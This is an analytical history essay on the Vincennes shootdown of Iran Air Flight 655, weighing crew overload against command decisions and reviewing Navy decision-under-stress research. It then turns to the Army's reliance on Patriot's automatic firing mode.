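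Fogarty's report states that no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at the same time, and that the data link therefore did not swap their tracks. Rogers describes a different error, in which an operator typed a number that had belonged to the airliner but had since been reassigned. The investigators' chronology records the change of number and the five-second selection, but their opinions do not discuss whether someone typed in the old number. According to Roberts, Rogers claims that the investigators were briefed on the number mix-up.

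The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* now treats the mix-up as fact, describing the answer to Rogers as true but about the wrong aircraft. The evidence does not justify that much certainty, because the ship did not tape its internal circuits and the exchange is known only from memory. A wrong lookup at 20 miles may well have introduced the high speed and the first idea of a descent, but it cannot have supplied the altitudes that the coordinator called out in the last half minute.

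### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty asked the Navy for medical help because the recordings and the testimony disagreed sharply. A psychiatrist and a physiologist came to Bahrain after the hearings closed on 19 July. Drawing on their analysis, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". He believed that the tactical information coordinator, once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously made the data fit an attack. The report called this scenario fulfillment. Crist thought this was the most reasonable explanation, because the coordinator's display must have shown the altitude rising while he reported it falling.

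The coordinator's behavior gives the idea some support. He kept to the F-14 label after his own check failed to confirm it, and he was reportedly yelling by the end. But he had believed in the F-14 since about 0650Z, and the altitudes on net 15 stayed correct for more than three minutes after that. If his expectations distorted what he saw, the distortion started very late. Scenario fulfillment also does not explain where the false numbers came from. It better explains why he and others did not notice that a number was wrong, since they expected to hear about a diving fighter.

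The medical evidence was divided. Fogarty signed his report on 28 July. According to Roberts, a medical team then spent three days with the captain and crew, leaving on 7 August. In its draft report, as Rogers later quoted it, the team called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would share the same misperception. The team found no psychological problems in the crew and recommended no changes.

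That objection is strong only if the men reached their conclusions separately, and Admiral Crowe noted that this was unclear. One man who said the altitude had dropped was at a console with no altitude display, so he must have heard it from somebody else. If one man on the circuit was wrong, several listeners could share his error without misreading anything.

In October 1988 five psychologists testified to Congress on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They relied on Fogarty's report and its endorsements, and said that predictable failures of judgment under stress had clearly contributed to the shootdown. Roberts objects that Fogarty's tentative interpretation was by then being treated as a finding. Her criticism is fair, because nobody had measured the crew's stress during the engagement and investigators began interviewing them only on 6 July. By then the ship had sent a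 report giving 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The identification supervisor remembered the same figures, so his testimony may reflect what he saw or what he had since read or heard.

### Why nobody corrected the reports

The consoles showed the correct altitude throughout, but the large screens showed neither live altitude nor any sign that the aircraft was climbing, so checking took deliberate effort. Crowe and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island in Virginia. Crowe concluded that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and recommended that the Navy consider marking aircraft as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the range gate follow a hooked aircraft.

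The crowded voice circuit, net 15, made it harder to correct wrong altitude reports. The coordinator testified that he used "every open spot" on it because he feared the officers were forgetting the aircraft during the gun battle. His updates filled the gaps in which someone else might have given the right altitude.

Golf Whiskey was the officer best placed to check him. He advised Rogers on the air picture, had served on the ship for five years and had a read-out directly in front of him. Crist wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the altitude increasing, but Golf Whiskey did not look. He was busy with his radio reports to the admiral and relied on men he had worked with before. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

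The anti-air warfare coordinator should have provided another check. Before the ship reached the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the Golf Whiskey seat, leaving an inexperienced officer as coordinator. The change also took away much of the coordinator's responsibility, and Fogarty's team found that he was acting largely as a console operator. The tactical information coordinator, whose reports most needed checking, considered the inexperienced officer weak and began to take the lead himself. Crowe wanted Golf Whiskey or the anti-air warfare coordinator to confirm important reports in future, especially any that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire.

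People who did notice the climb had little effect. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had seen the aircraft rising slowly at 8,000 to 9,000 feet. Two men aboard the Sides identified the track as the regular airliner from Bandar Abbas. They said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. According to Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain of the Sides did not pass on his assessment that the aircraft was civilian because he assumed the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture.

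## Was the Vincennes error due to overload or to command decisions?

### The official verdicts

Four officials judged the shootdown in the summer of 1988. All cleared Captain Rogers, but they disagreed about how much the crew's false reports had mattered.

In his US Department of Defense report, Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. He thought Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly and acted prudently, given what he knew and how little time he had. But Fogarty also wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computers, he "might not have engaged" the aircraft. The crew's spoken reports are therefore a possible cause of the deaths. Fogarty thought Rogers had very little time to check them because he was busy with the Iranian boats.

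General Crist agreed on 5 August that Rogers had made the right decision on the facts available to him. He criticized Golf Whiskey, the captain's air-warfare adviser, much more strongly for telling Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was diving toward the ship. Crist thought this last report "may have been pivotal". He also said he would correct the standing guidance that labeled every track from Iran an "unknown assumed enemy".

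According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Defense Secretary Carlucci withdrew a proposed letter of censure for Lieutenant Commander Lustig, who had not adequately verified the information he passed to the captain. This description fits the officer called Golf Whiskey. Carlucci approved the investigation on 19 August, and nobody was punished.

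Admiral Crowe, who had signed his endorsement the day before, considered each error separately and asked whether a real attacker could have looked the same. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In Crowe's view, neither its transponder code nor its position in an air corridor would have ruled it out as a threat, and even at 13,000 feet and nine miles away it was low enough to attack. He told reporters that the errors were not decisive even taken together.

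Crowe's argument relies heavily on the "assumed enemy" label, which Crist had just decided to change. If a crew presumes that every aircraft from Bandar Abbas is hostile, and no transponder code can prove otherwise, they have to judge an airliner mainly by how it flies. Altitude then matters a great deal, and a false report of a descent removes the best evidence in the airliner's favor. Crowe's verdict also fits poorly with his own recommendation for better displays, which would be an odd priority if better information would have changed nothing.

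Shuger, a former naval officer who had served in the Gulf, dismissed Crowe's statement as public relations in *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?* and blamed poor preparation. With an hour's work the night before, the crew could have written the day's flights on a status board or stored them in the ship's computers. Nobody had done so, so a crew member had to leaf through a thick airline guide with the aircraft already in the air. He missed the listing for Flight 655. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes this oversight partly to the dark room, a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's 27-minute delay.

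Crowe and Fogarty also differed over Iran's responsibility. Fogarty wrote that Iran must share it, while Crowe held Iran principally responsible because its boats had started the battle and it had let an airliner fly into the middle of the fighting. Fogarty's team found that the Iranian military had sometimes warned the Bandar Abbas tower of nearby fighting but did not do so on 3 July. There was little time for a warning, however, because the airliner took off four minutes after the Vincennes opened fire.

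All these judgments came from within one chain of command. Fogarty was Crist's director of policy and plans, and he was investigating forces under Crist's command. His team published data that contradicted the crew's testimony, so he did not simply protect them. But David Evans, a retired Marine officer who wrote the U.S. Naval Institute's case study, points out that none of the senior officers discussed the decisions that had created the time pressure.

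### The view from the Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. The frigate's captain, Commander David Carlson, had taken command about a month earlier. The data link gave him nearly the same picture Rogers had, including the F-14 label, but he decided the aircraft was not a threat.

| | Vincennes | Sides |
|---|---|---|
| First radar contact | 47 miles | About 32 miles |
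| Source of the F-14 label | Its own crew | The Vincennes |
| Altitude as the captain understood it | Falling in the last half minute | Rising |
| How he learned it | From Golf Whiskey | He looked at a console |
| Fighter radar detected | None | None |
| Direction of the aircraft | Toward the ship | Toward the Vincennes |
| Other work | Gun battle, jammed gun, helicopter, patrol plane, two frigates to direct | Patrol plane, radio warnings |

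Carlson described his reasoning to Evans in 1992. When he first looked, the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. He had his crew point a fire-control radar at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but this aircraft kept coming. When he looked again, it was higher and faster. He concluded that it was no threat because it was climbing, flying slowly through the middle of his missiles' range and sending no radar signals. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship.

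The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. But by his own account, he still believed it was an F-14 and thought it harmless because of the way it was flying. The wrong identification therefore did not make a shot inevitable, even for a captain who accepted it.

Carlson had a much easier job than Rogers. Nobody was shooting at his ship, the aircraft was not heading toward him, and nobody told him it was diving. The comparison cannot separate the effect of Rogers's workload from the effects of danger and temperament. Carlson also gave this account after he had become Rogers's best-known critic.

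Information also failed to reach Carlson, the captain of the Sides, who learned only after the missiles had hit that some of his crew had recognized the airliner. His ship was much less busy than the Vincennes, so overload is a weak explanation for that delay. He later blamed himself for not asking the Vincennes to check the transponder code again.

### Did Rogers seek the fight?

Carlson published his criticism in the September 1989 issue of *Proceedings*, the Naval Institute's magazine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he said officers in the Gulf had nicknamed the cruiser "Robo Cruiser" for its consistently aggressive behavior. He suspected its crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do.

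His main example before July was an encounter on 2 June, when an Iranian frigate stopped a merchant ship to search it for war cargo. Rogers moved close to the frigate and ordered the Sides to take position behind it. Captain Robert Hattan, who still commanded the Sides, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed with Hattan, took the Sides out of Rogers's control and told Rogers to back off and watch. In his 1992 book *Storm Center*, Rogers presented himself as cautious in this encounter and dated it to 14 June, a date he later conceded was wrong. Hattan confirmed the episode to Evans, so the charge of aggressiveness does not depend on Carlson alone.

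In July 1992 Newsweek published "Sea of Lies", an investigation by John Barry and Roger Charles with ABC's *Nightline*. As Roberts summarizes it, they blamed an overeager captain and a panicked crew, and accused the Navy of a cover-up. They also reported that Fogarty's team had never interviewed some key witnesses, including the surface warfare commander in Bahrain.

The critics' case about 3 July begins with the ship's helicopter. Its pilot had orders to stay at least four miles from the Iranian boats. He admitted under oath that he had flown within two or three miles of them, though he denied it in a letter to Newsweek four years later. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Iranians fired ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning.

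Rogers then headed north at full speed. He told Evans that he wanted to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. Evans objects that the missiles already covered it and that it could fly away at three times the ship's speed. Rogers gave the Navy Times a different reason, that he lost radio contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles. The two reasons are compatible, but neither required him to go on to fight the boats once the helicopter was safe.

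Video from the cruiser's bridge shows the ship passing two Iranian boats on the way, one apparently stopped and the other with its crew relaxing on deck. At about that time, Rogers was asking for permission to fire at boats he described as closing on his ships. Carlson thought the request made no sense, because a captain under real threat did not need permission. Rogers replied that he had been trained to ask his superior.

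The pursuit also reduced the time Rogers had to deal with the airliner. Evans argues that a slower approach would have let him sort out the boats first and given him more time for the air picture. The Naval History and Heritage Command adds that Rogers had earlier moved the ship 50 miles from its air defense station near Abu Musa Island as a precaution, and that the destroyer squadron's commander had countermanded the move. According to Fogarty's report, however, that commander sent the Vincennes north. The distance mattered regardless of who was responsible, because 50 miles is about eight minutes of flying at the airliner's final speed, longer than the time between its takeoff and the missile launch.

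Rogers never accepted the criticism. When the ship came home, he told reporters that he had reviewed the 189 seconds a thousand times and that his decisions were correct. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home*, he said the crew had no other choice because the airliner had given no sign that it was harmless. His defense covers the decision to fire but not the half hour before the airliner took off. RealClearHistory's *Iran Airliner Shootdown* (2018) suggests a motive for his actions in that half hour, describing an officer who had joined the Navy late, had prepared for combat throughout his career and saw the cruiser as a route to promotion. That may be true, but it can't be tested against the tapes or the video.

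Rogers's superiors also made decisions that mattered. The Secretary of Defense approved the cruiser's deployment over the objections of the Navy's most senior officer, Admiral Carlisle Trost. Crowe defended the deployment on the grounds that Aegis was the best protection against Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles, which could hit a ship within seconds of launch. Evans replies that Rogers used the ship to chase small boats instead. Rear Admiral Less gave Rogers permission to fire on the boats without knowing that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters, and later agreed to the attack on the aircraft. Less had no usable real-time data link, so he could not have checked the ship's reports about the boats or the aircraft.

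### Iranian waters and the charge of a cover-up

At about 0640Z the Vincennes and the Montgomery crossed the 12-mile limit into Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders. But Crowe said at his first press conference that the Vincennes had been in international waters, and President Reagan wrote the same to Congress on 4 July. Ten days later Vice President Bush told the United Nations that the ship had gone to help a neutral vessel under attack. Iranian boats had been threatening merchant ships earlier that morning, but the boats that Rogers pursued were not attacking any.

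The published version of Fogarty's report did not mention the crossing. The Naval History and Heritage Command says that censors removed it from the report before release. Evans suspects that the approaching presidential election encouraged the omission, but he cites no document to support this.

In December 1988 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, published an inquiry that used navigation data from US naval officers to place the cruiser well inside Iranian waters. The inquiry also criticized the radio warnings, finding that the ship had sent them on the wrong frequency, according to Ghasemi (2004) in *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

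Congress held hearings in September and October 1988, before these disputes became public, and returned to the subject after the Newsweek article. The House Armed Services Committee's *The July 3, 1988 attack by the Vincennes on an Iranian aircraft* (1993) records Crowe's testimony on 21 July 1992. The week before he testified, Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that he was angrily denying a cover-up and had already refuted another of Newsweek's claims, about secret seizures of Iranian ships.

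At the hearing, Crowe called the evidence for a cover-up slim. He conceded that the tapes showed the ship entering Iranian waters, but argued that it had a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters peacefully. Evans's objection that the cruiser was chasing boats, not passing through, is hard to answer. When a congressman asked whether he found any fault with Rogers, Crowe said he saw no "malperformance of a criminal nature". The Navy normally applies a much higher standard to its captains and can hold them accountable for mistakes that are not crimes.

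Rogers continued to deny that he had been in Iranian waters, and on television that month he called the matter "a problem of semantics".

Iran maintains that the United States shot down the airliner deliberately and committed a war crime. The evidence does not support the claim that the crew intended to kill civilians, since they addressed their warnings to a fighter and then reported destroying one. Iran took its case to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million *ex gratia* (without accepting legal liability) for the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The court never ruled on the shootdown. Ghasemi cites the court's 2003 judgment against American actions in the Gulf, but that case concerned attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

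### Explanations based on the organization

In her 1992 thesis, Dotterway examined the organization rather than individual factors such as the crew's stress or the captain's temperament. She mapped the ship's surroundings, tasks, technology, structure, people and culture, then drew the events as a network of causes and effects and looked for feedback loops.

Negative feedback corrects a deviation, as when a pilot notices the aircraft drifting and steers back, while positive feedback makes a deviation grow. Dotterway found many positive loops in the events of 3 July and only one negative loop. She argued that the crew failed to distinguish two aircraft mainly because of this lack of correction, and that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought.

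The two aircraft in Dotterway's account are the airliner and a US Navy A-6, and there is little evidence that operators confused them. Her argument about feedback does not depend on the A-6, though. The timetable search, the officer's warning about a commercial aircraft, and the climb on Carlson's screen could each have corrected the mistake, but none did. Her count of feedback loops is less persuasive, because she drew the diagram knowing the outcome, and its arrows do not show how strong each influence was. Roberts praises the method and recommends that future investigations include sociologists and systems analysts, but she was Dotterway's principal adviser, so her praise is not independent.

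Gene Rochlin's book *Trapped in the Net* treats the shootdown as an example of the unexpected consequences of computerization. Ghasemi's account, which draws on the book, argues that the Navy put the ship in a situation it was never designed for because commanders trusted it to make quick and accurate judgments among civilian traffic. It also describes the decision to fire as fairly calm and deliberate, based on officers' advice that contradicted the electronic data. However, Ghasemi is unreliable on some details and appears to confuse Golf Whiskey with the inexperienced anti-air warfare coordinator.

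Fogarty's opinions support part of this argument. He wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach farther and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. The setting made a mistake more likely but not inevitable, since the captain of the Sides, in the same waters with less advanced equipment, held his fire.

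### What the records settle

The Vincennes was in Iranian waters. The cruiser's own tapes, the ICAO inquiry and the Navy's history office all place it there, and no comparable evidence supports Rogers's denial.

The order of events in the gun battle is nearly as clear. The boats turned toward the Vincennes about a minute after Rogers received permission to fire, so he was not responding to that turn when he asked for permission, although somebody had shot at his helicopter earlier. Reagan put the turn at about 10:42 local time (0642Z) in his letter of 4 July 1988, which Ghasemi reprints, but did not mention that permission had come first. Evans mistakenly thought that the time of the turn had stayed hidden until Crowe gave it in his 1992 testimony.

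The records cannot show whether Rogers would have fired at the aircraft without the false report that it was descending. Fogarty's and Crist's opinions suggest that he might not have, and Carlson's decision makes that more plausible, but Rogers testified that the report was only one piece of information among many. The records also cannot show whether he went north looking for a fight or because he believed his helicopter was in danger.

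Overload and command decisions both contributed to the error. During the last four minutes, Rogers had more to follow than he could check, and he relied on reports that were wrong. Much of that load came from a gun battle that he had asked permission to start, in waters he had orders to stay out of. A better display might have corrected the altitude report, but it would not have kept the ship out of the battle.

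## What did the Navy's research on stress and decisions find?

The Navy's main scientific response to the shootdown was the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research program. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) traces the program to the inquiry in Congress, which had suggested that emotional stress contributed to the error. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) also cites the 1987 attack on the Stark, whose captain had held his fire against an aircraft that then hit his ship. The program therefore had to guard against two opposite mistakes, since making captains slower to shoot might have saved Flight 655 but would not have made a ship like the Stark any safer.

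The Office of Naval Technology, and later the Office of Naval Research, funded the program, which lasted about nine years and was in its final stage in June 1999. A laboratory in San Diego worked on displays and another in Orlando on training. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) lists the researchers' tasks as defining the critical decisions, examining how stress affects them, and developing principles for decision aids, training and displays. Much of this research is useful even if Dotterway was right that stress was not the main problem, because a screen that shows an aircraft climbing gives feedback to calm crews as well as frightened ones.

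### Recognizing a pattern, building a story

The psychologist Gary Klein studied experienced people at work and described how they make decisions in his recognition-primed decision model (Klein, 1993, in *Decision Making in Action*). An experienced person sees that a situation resembles a familiar type. The match suggests which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what response has worked before. If there is time, the person imagines carrying out that response and changes or drops it if it seems likely to fail. Klein found that experienced people rarely follow the process described in traditional decision theory, in which a person lists the options, scores each on several criteria and picks the one with the highest total.

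George Kaempf and two colleagues looked for this pattern among commanders on Aegis cruisers in a 1993 study, which Hutchins and colleagues summarize. They broke 14 real incidents down into 183 decisions. In 103 of these, the officers were working out what was going on. About 87% of the time they recognized a pattern. In the other 13% they built a story, meaning a causal explanation that tied together incomplete or conflicting facts, as jurors do with trial evidence. The other 80 decisions were about what to do. The officers recognized a suitable action in 95% of these and compared several options in only 5%. Klein later co-wrote *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996) with Kaempf.

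Analysts produced these percentages by sorting the decisions into categories. The percentages describe how officers reached a judgment, not how often they were right, but they do suggest why a wrong first judgment is so dangerous. A crew that has identified an aircraft as an attacking F-14 also expects a dive, watches for one and has a response ready. Contrary facts don't necessarily change the crew's mind, because people can add an assumption to explain them. On the Vincennes, the lack of fighter radar signals could still fit an attack if the F-14 had its radar off.

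Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, also cite findings that people form only a few explanations from early data and struggle to add more, even when later data contradict them. But psychologists disagreed about how to judge this behavior. In the same book as Klein's chapter, Marvin Cohen challenged the prevailing view of decision biases and questioned how researchers decide that something is an error. Keeping to a first explanation is often sensible and becomes a mistake only when the evidence against it is good enough.

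### How experienced officers performed with existing displays

Hutchins and colleagues first measured how well officers did with the Navy's existing displays. They tested six pairs of active-duty officers in a laboratory that simulated an Aegis CIC on personal computers. One officer in each pair acted as captain and the other as tactical action officer, while four other Navy personnel played the supporting crew. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 important contacts in each and many others in the background.

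Raters counted a mean of 14 errors that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment, with a range from 9 to 22. On average, the officers took only half the actions that the rules of engagement required.

Most of the errors were failures to act, such as not defending the ship when an approaching aircraft was close enough to fire. Such failures are more like what happened on the Stark than on the Vincennes. The only aircraft the officers wrongly engaged were two Mirage F-1 fighters, but the raters objected to the steps the officers had skipped beforehand, and not necessarily to the decision to fire.

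Other mistakes more closely resembled those of 3 July. Morrison and colleagues report that officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. The officers were not under fire, so ordinary limits of memory and attention seem enough to cause such errors. But the experiment had no easy scenario for comparison, so it could not show how many errors the heavy workload had caused.

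### A display that listed evidence for and against a threat

The San Diego researchers then built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer. They wanted it to organize the data but leave the decision to the officers. One panel plotted a track's altitude against its distance from the ship and showed its past positions, so officers could see a climb at a glance. A later version added an arrow for rising or falling altitude, much like the marking Admiral Crowe had recommended in 1988.

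Another panel, "basis for assessment", was meant to stop officers from settling on one story too early. It worked as follows:

1. The officer selected a track, and the panel showed the computer's assessment of it as a threat, a non-threat or unknown.
2. It listed the evidence that supported this assessment.
3. It listed the evidence against it.
4. It listed missing information and the assumptions that the officer would have to accept. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, the officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon. A friendly aircraft could then go and look.
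5. The officer could consider a different assessment and see how well the same data supported it.

For Flight 655, such a panel could have listed the departure from Bandar Abbas, the shrinking distance and the radio silence as evidence of a threat, and the climb and lack of fighter radar as evidence against one. The reported Mode 2 code might not have appeared, because the ship's main computers never recorded one for this aircraft. The officers who tried the panel thought it helped substantially with ambiguous tracks when they had time to use it, but Rogers might still have had too little time to read the lists.

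### The display experiment

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display with eight expert teams, concentrating on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team went through four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with only the usual equipment and two with the prototype added. The missions had many contacts, little time and several aircraft whose intentions were unclear. The researchers varied the order of the missions and the equipment so that practice would not favor either setup.

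At set times, the officers had to name the tracks that most concerned them, and the researchers compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a mission, but not late in it, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

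The officers had less need to ask for basic facts. They exchanged significantly less sensor data by voice, and a smaller share of their clarifying messages concerned speed, altitude, transponder replies or a track's identity. This might have helped on the Vincennes, where wrong altitudes had spread over a crowded voice circuit.

Several things did not improve:

- Teams warned about as many aircraft as before and pointed fire-control radar at about as many. Some experts thought this was a poor measure, because a captain with a clear picture may have good reason not to provoke an aircraft.
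- They asked just as often where a track was or how it had responded to warnings, because the prototype did not show this.
- The share of their conversation that concerned critical tracks rose slightly, but not significantly.

The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They disliked one panel, which used colored squares to show how well a track matched a typical threat, and the designers removed it.

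The experiment did not report a reduction in shots at harmless aircraft, the most important outcome for the Vincennes case. Officers thought the evidence panel would help prevent those mistakes, which is encouraging but only an opinion. The researchers also could not measure each panel's effect separately, so the improvements may have come mainly from the simpler panels the officers used more often.

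### The team-training experiment

A company called Alphatech designed a separate experiment, Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training, to test whether teams could learn to cope with overload. Green analyzed the results from 12 five-person teams, none of which had a captain, at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey and the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport. The participants at Monterey were students from all the services and one civilian, but every tactical action officer there had real CIC experience.

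All the scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf. Each team completed one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before training and another of each afterward. The researchers raised the stress by adding work and making the contacts more ambiguous.

Four teams received no significant training. Another four learned to recognize signs of stress, help overloaded teammates and pass on information before being asked. They watched videos of good and bad teamwork, then practiced in two scenarios. The last four had the same training, and their tactical action officers also gave a short report on the situation every three minutes. Observers scored each team from 1 to 7 on 12 aspects of performance and 15 aspects of teamwork.

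| Group | Performance before | Performance after | Gain in performance | Gain in teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant training | 3.56 | 3.58 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Team training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Team training and regular reports | 4.69 | 5.52 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Training had a statistically significant effect on both performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). But the teams that heard regular reports had been much better from the start, and they gained only 0.11 points more in performance than the teams with training alone. Green did not test whether that difference was statistically significant.

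The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the analysis treated each team's low-stress and high-stress scores as separate results, giving 24 data points from only 12 teams. The two schools also used different observers, whose scoring differed enough for Green to ask whether this difference had affected the results.

Regular reports could also reinforce a mistaken assessment. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, describes an earlier TADMUS experiment in which hearing the leader's current assessment increased teams' error rates. Green therefore recommended training subordinates to speak up when they disagreed. Volunteered information can also reinforce a mistake, as the false altitude reports did on the Vincennes.

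### Does a simulator show what happens in combat?

Green found no significant difference in performance between the low-stress and high-stress scenarios (p = 0.402). The training may therefore have improved teamwork in general without specifically protecting teams against stress. Sperry, who analyzed data from the same experiment, found that high stress did reduce teams' communication and coordination. He also found that the best teams reported heavier workloads than the others, so a heavy reported workload is not a reliable sign that a team is failing.

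Green, a naval officer, doubted that any experiment could reproduce the stress of real operations. He thought a single unknown aircraft could frighten a ship's crew as much as a screen full of contacts. The simulator also had no gunfire, no violent turns and no chance of dying. According to *Evaluating Stress Manipulations in C2 Training* (2026), researchers still have a poor understanding of whether the stress they add to command-and-control exercises has the intended effects.

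The experiments are more convincing about memory and attention than about fear. An officer who forgets an altitude at a quiet desk is unlikely to remember it better in battle, so a display that makes remembering unnecessary should help there too. The experiments give less reason to expect that people will keep using new teamwork habits when they are afraid.

### What reached the fleet

*Making Decisions Under Stress* (Cannon-Bowers and Salas, 1998) brings together the program's first seven years of work, with an emphasis on training individuals and teams. Training was also the part the Navy most clearly adopted. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) describes one product, team dimensional training, in which a crew reviews its own teamwork after an exercise. The members recall specific good and bad examples of how they shared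 information, communicated, supported each other and took the initiative, then agree on what to improve. A separate Navy program developed this method further for instructors aboard ships.

The Surface Warfare Officers School was also using the program's simulator, and students who joined the final TADMUS experiment already had at least 48 hours of experience on it. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe another product, a self-paced computer course in tactical decisions. It was developed while smaller budgets and crews were pushing the Navy to do more training aboard ship.

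The final experiment was to compare eight teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. All the TADMUS training would have taken about 12.5 hours, so Johnston and colleagues chose a program of about 5.5 hours. They published the plan in 1999, when only four teams had finished, and gave no results.

None of these reports describes an Aegis ship using the display in operations. In 1999 the display still ran beside the simulator without exchanging data with it. In later work for the Navy, *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher were still proposing guidelines for a display to help crews judge whether an aircraft was a threat.

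## Why was Patriot set to engage automatically in 2003?

The Navy's researchers designed their display so that officers would still make the decisions, while the Army was automating more of Patriot's firing process. When Patriot was new, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, but its batteries went to war in 2003 relying heavily on it.

### A mode from nuclear missile defense

From the late 1970s until Patriot entered service in January 1984, Hawley worked on studies of the system's development. An engineer at a main contractor once told him that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational US defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

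Safeguard was built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once its operators had permission to fire, the computers ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable choice, because a country under nuclear attack would accept a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and its computers have many more chances to mislabel something.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army's previous air defense missile, but its automatic mode was much more automated. The computers ran the engagement, and the crew had few ways to influence it while they did. Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none.

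Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode from the start. Hawley's early studies supported the opposite view, and he considered the firing rules too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In 1984 the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode. It stayed in the system because it was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

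### What changed in 1991

Patriot began as an anti-aircraft system. Upgrades that began in 1988 gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and the Army used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Those engagements were too fast for manual control, so crews switched to automatic mode.

The mode caused trouble almost immediately. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a later official history, records 20 occasions between 18 and 23 January 1991 when Patriot radars detected missiles that did not exist. Batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at these false targets; reports differ on the number. The first false detection came two days before Iraq's first real missile attack on the area.

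The Patriot radar picked up stray radio energy through its unshielded back, and flawed software treated that energy as a target. The energy came from American equipment, including radar planes, jamming pods on fighters, and communications systems. The Army fixed the problem with new software and makeshift shrouds.

According to the official history, soldiers had no part in the decision to fire during those early days. Patriot units later changed to a manual mode in which operators decided when to shoot, which complicates the idea that the war made automatic fire normal. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the missile engagements of both Gulf wars as fully automatic, with operators monitoring. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the manual mode gave operators only the final decision and left the other steps to the computers.

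Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, grew complacent and began to rely routinely on automatic mode.

The record behind that confidence turned out to be poor. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that the Army first claimed Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then lowered the figure to 24. According to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Congress's auditors concluded in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about 9% of the reported intercepts. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been weak evidence that automatic mode was safe for friendly aircraft, because a system that hits every missile can still mistake a jet for one.

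### The case for automatic fire

Automatic mode is well justified in a saturation attack, when an enemy launches too many missiles at once for a crew to handle individually.

Suppose 20 missiles take off together and each will land in three minutes. By Bertuccelli's rough estimates, detecting a missile and preparing the interceptor take 40 seconds, which leaves at most 140 seconds for checking targets. A crew that checks them one at a time can approve shots at 14 of the 20 if each check takes 10 seconds, but only two if each takes a minute. The real numbers would be lower, because the interceptors also need time to reach their targets.

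Hawley accepts this argument, although he is one of the mode's main critics. He warns that operators can trust a computer too little as well as too much, and that a crew insisting on supervising every step during a mass attack could be overwhelmed.

The possible death tolls also favor firing. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to launch at a real missile could kill thousands, while launching by mistake at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. The higher figure assumes a very destructive warhead, and the comparison leaves out how likely each mistake is. But a commander who expects chemical weapons has good reason to worry more about letting a missile through than about hitting a friendly aircraft.
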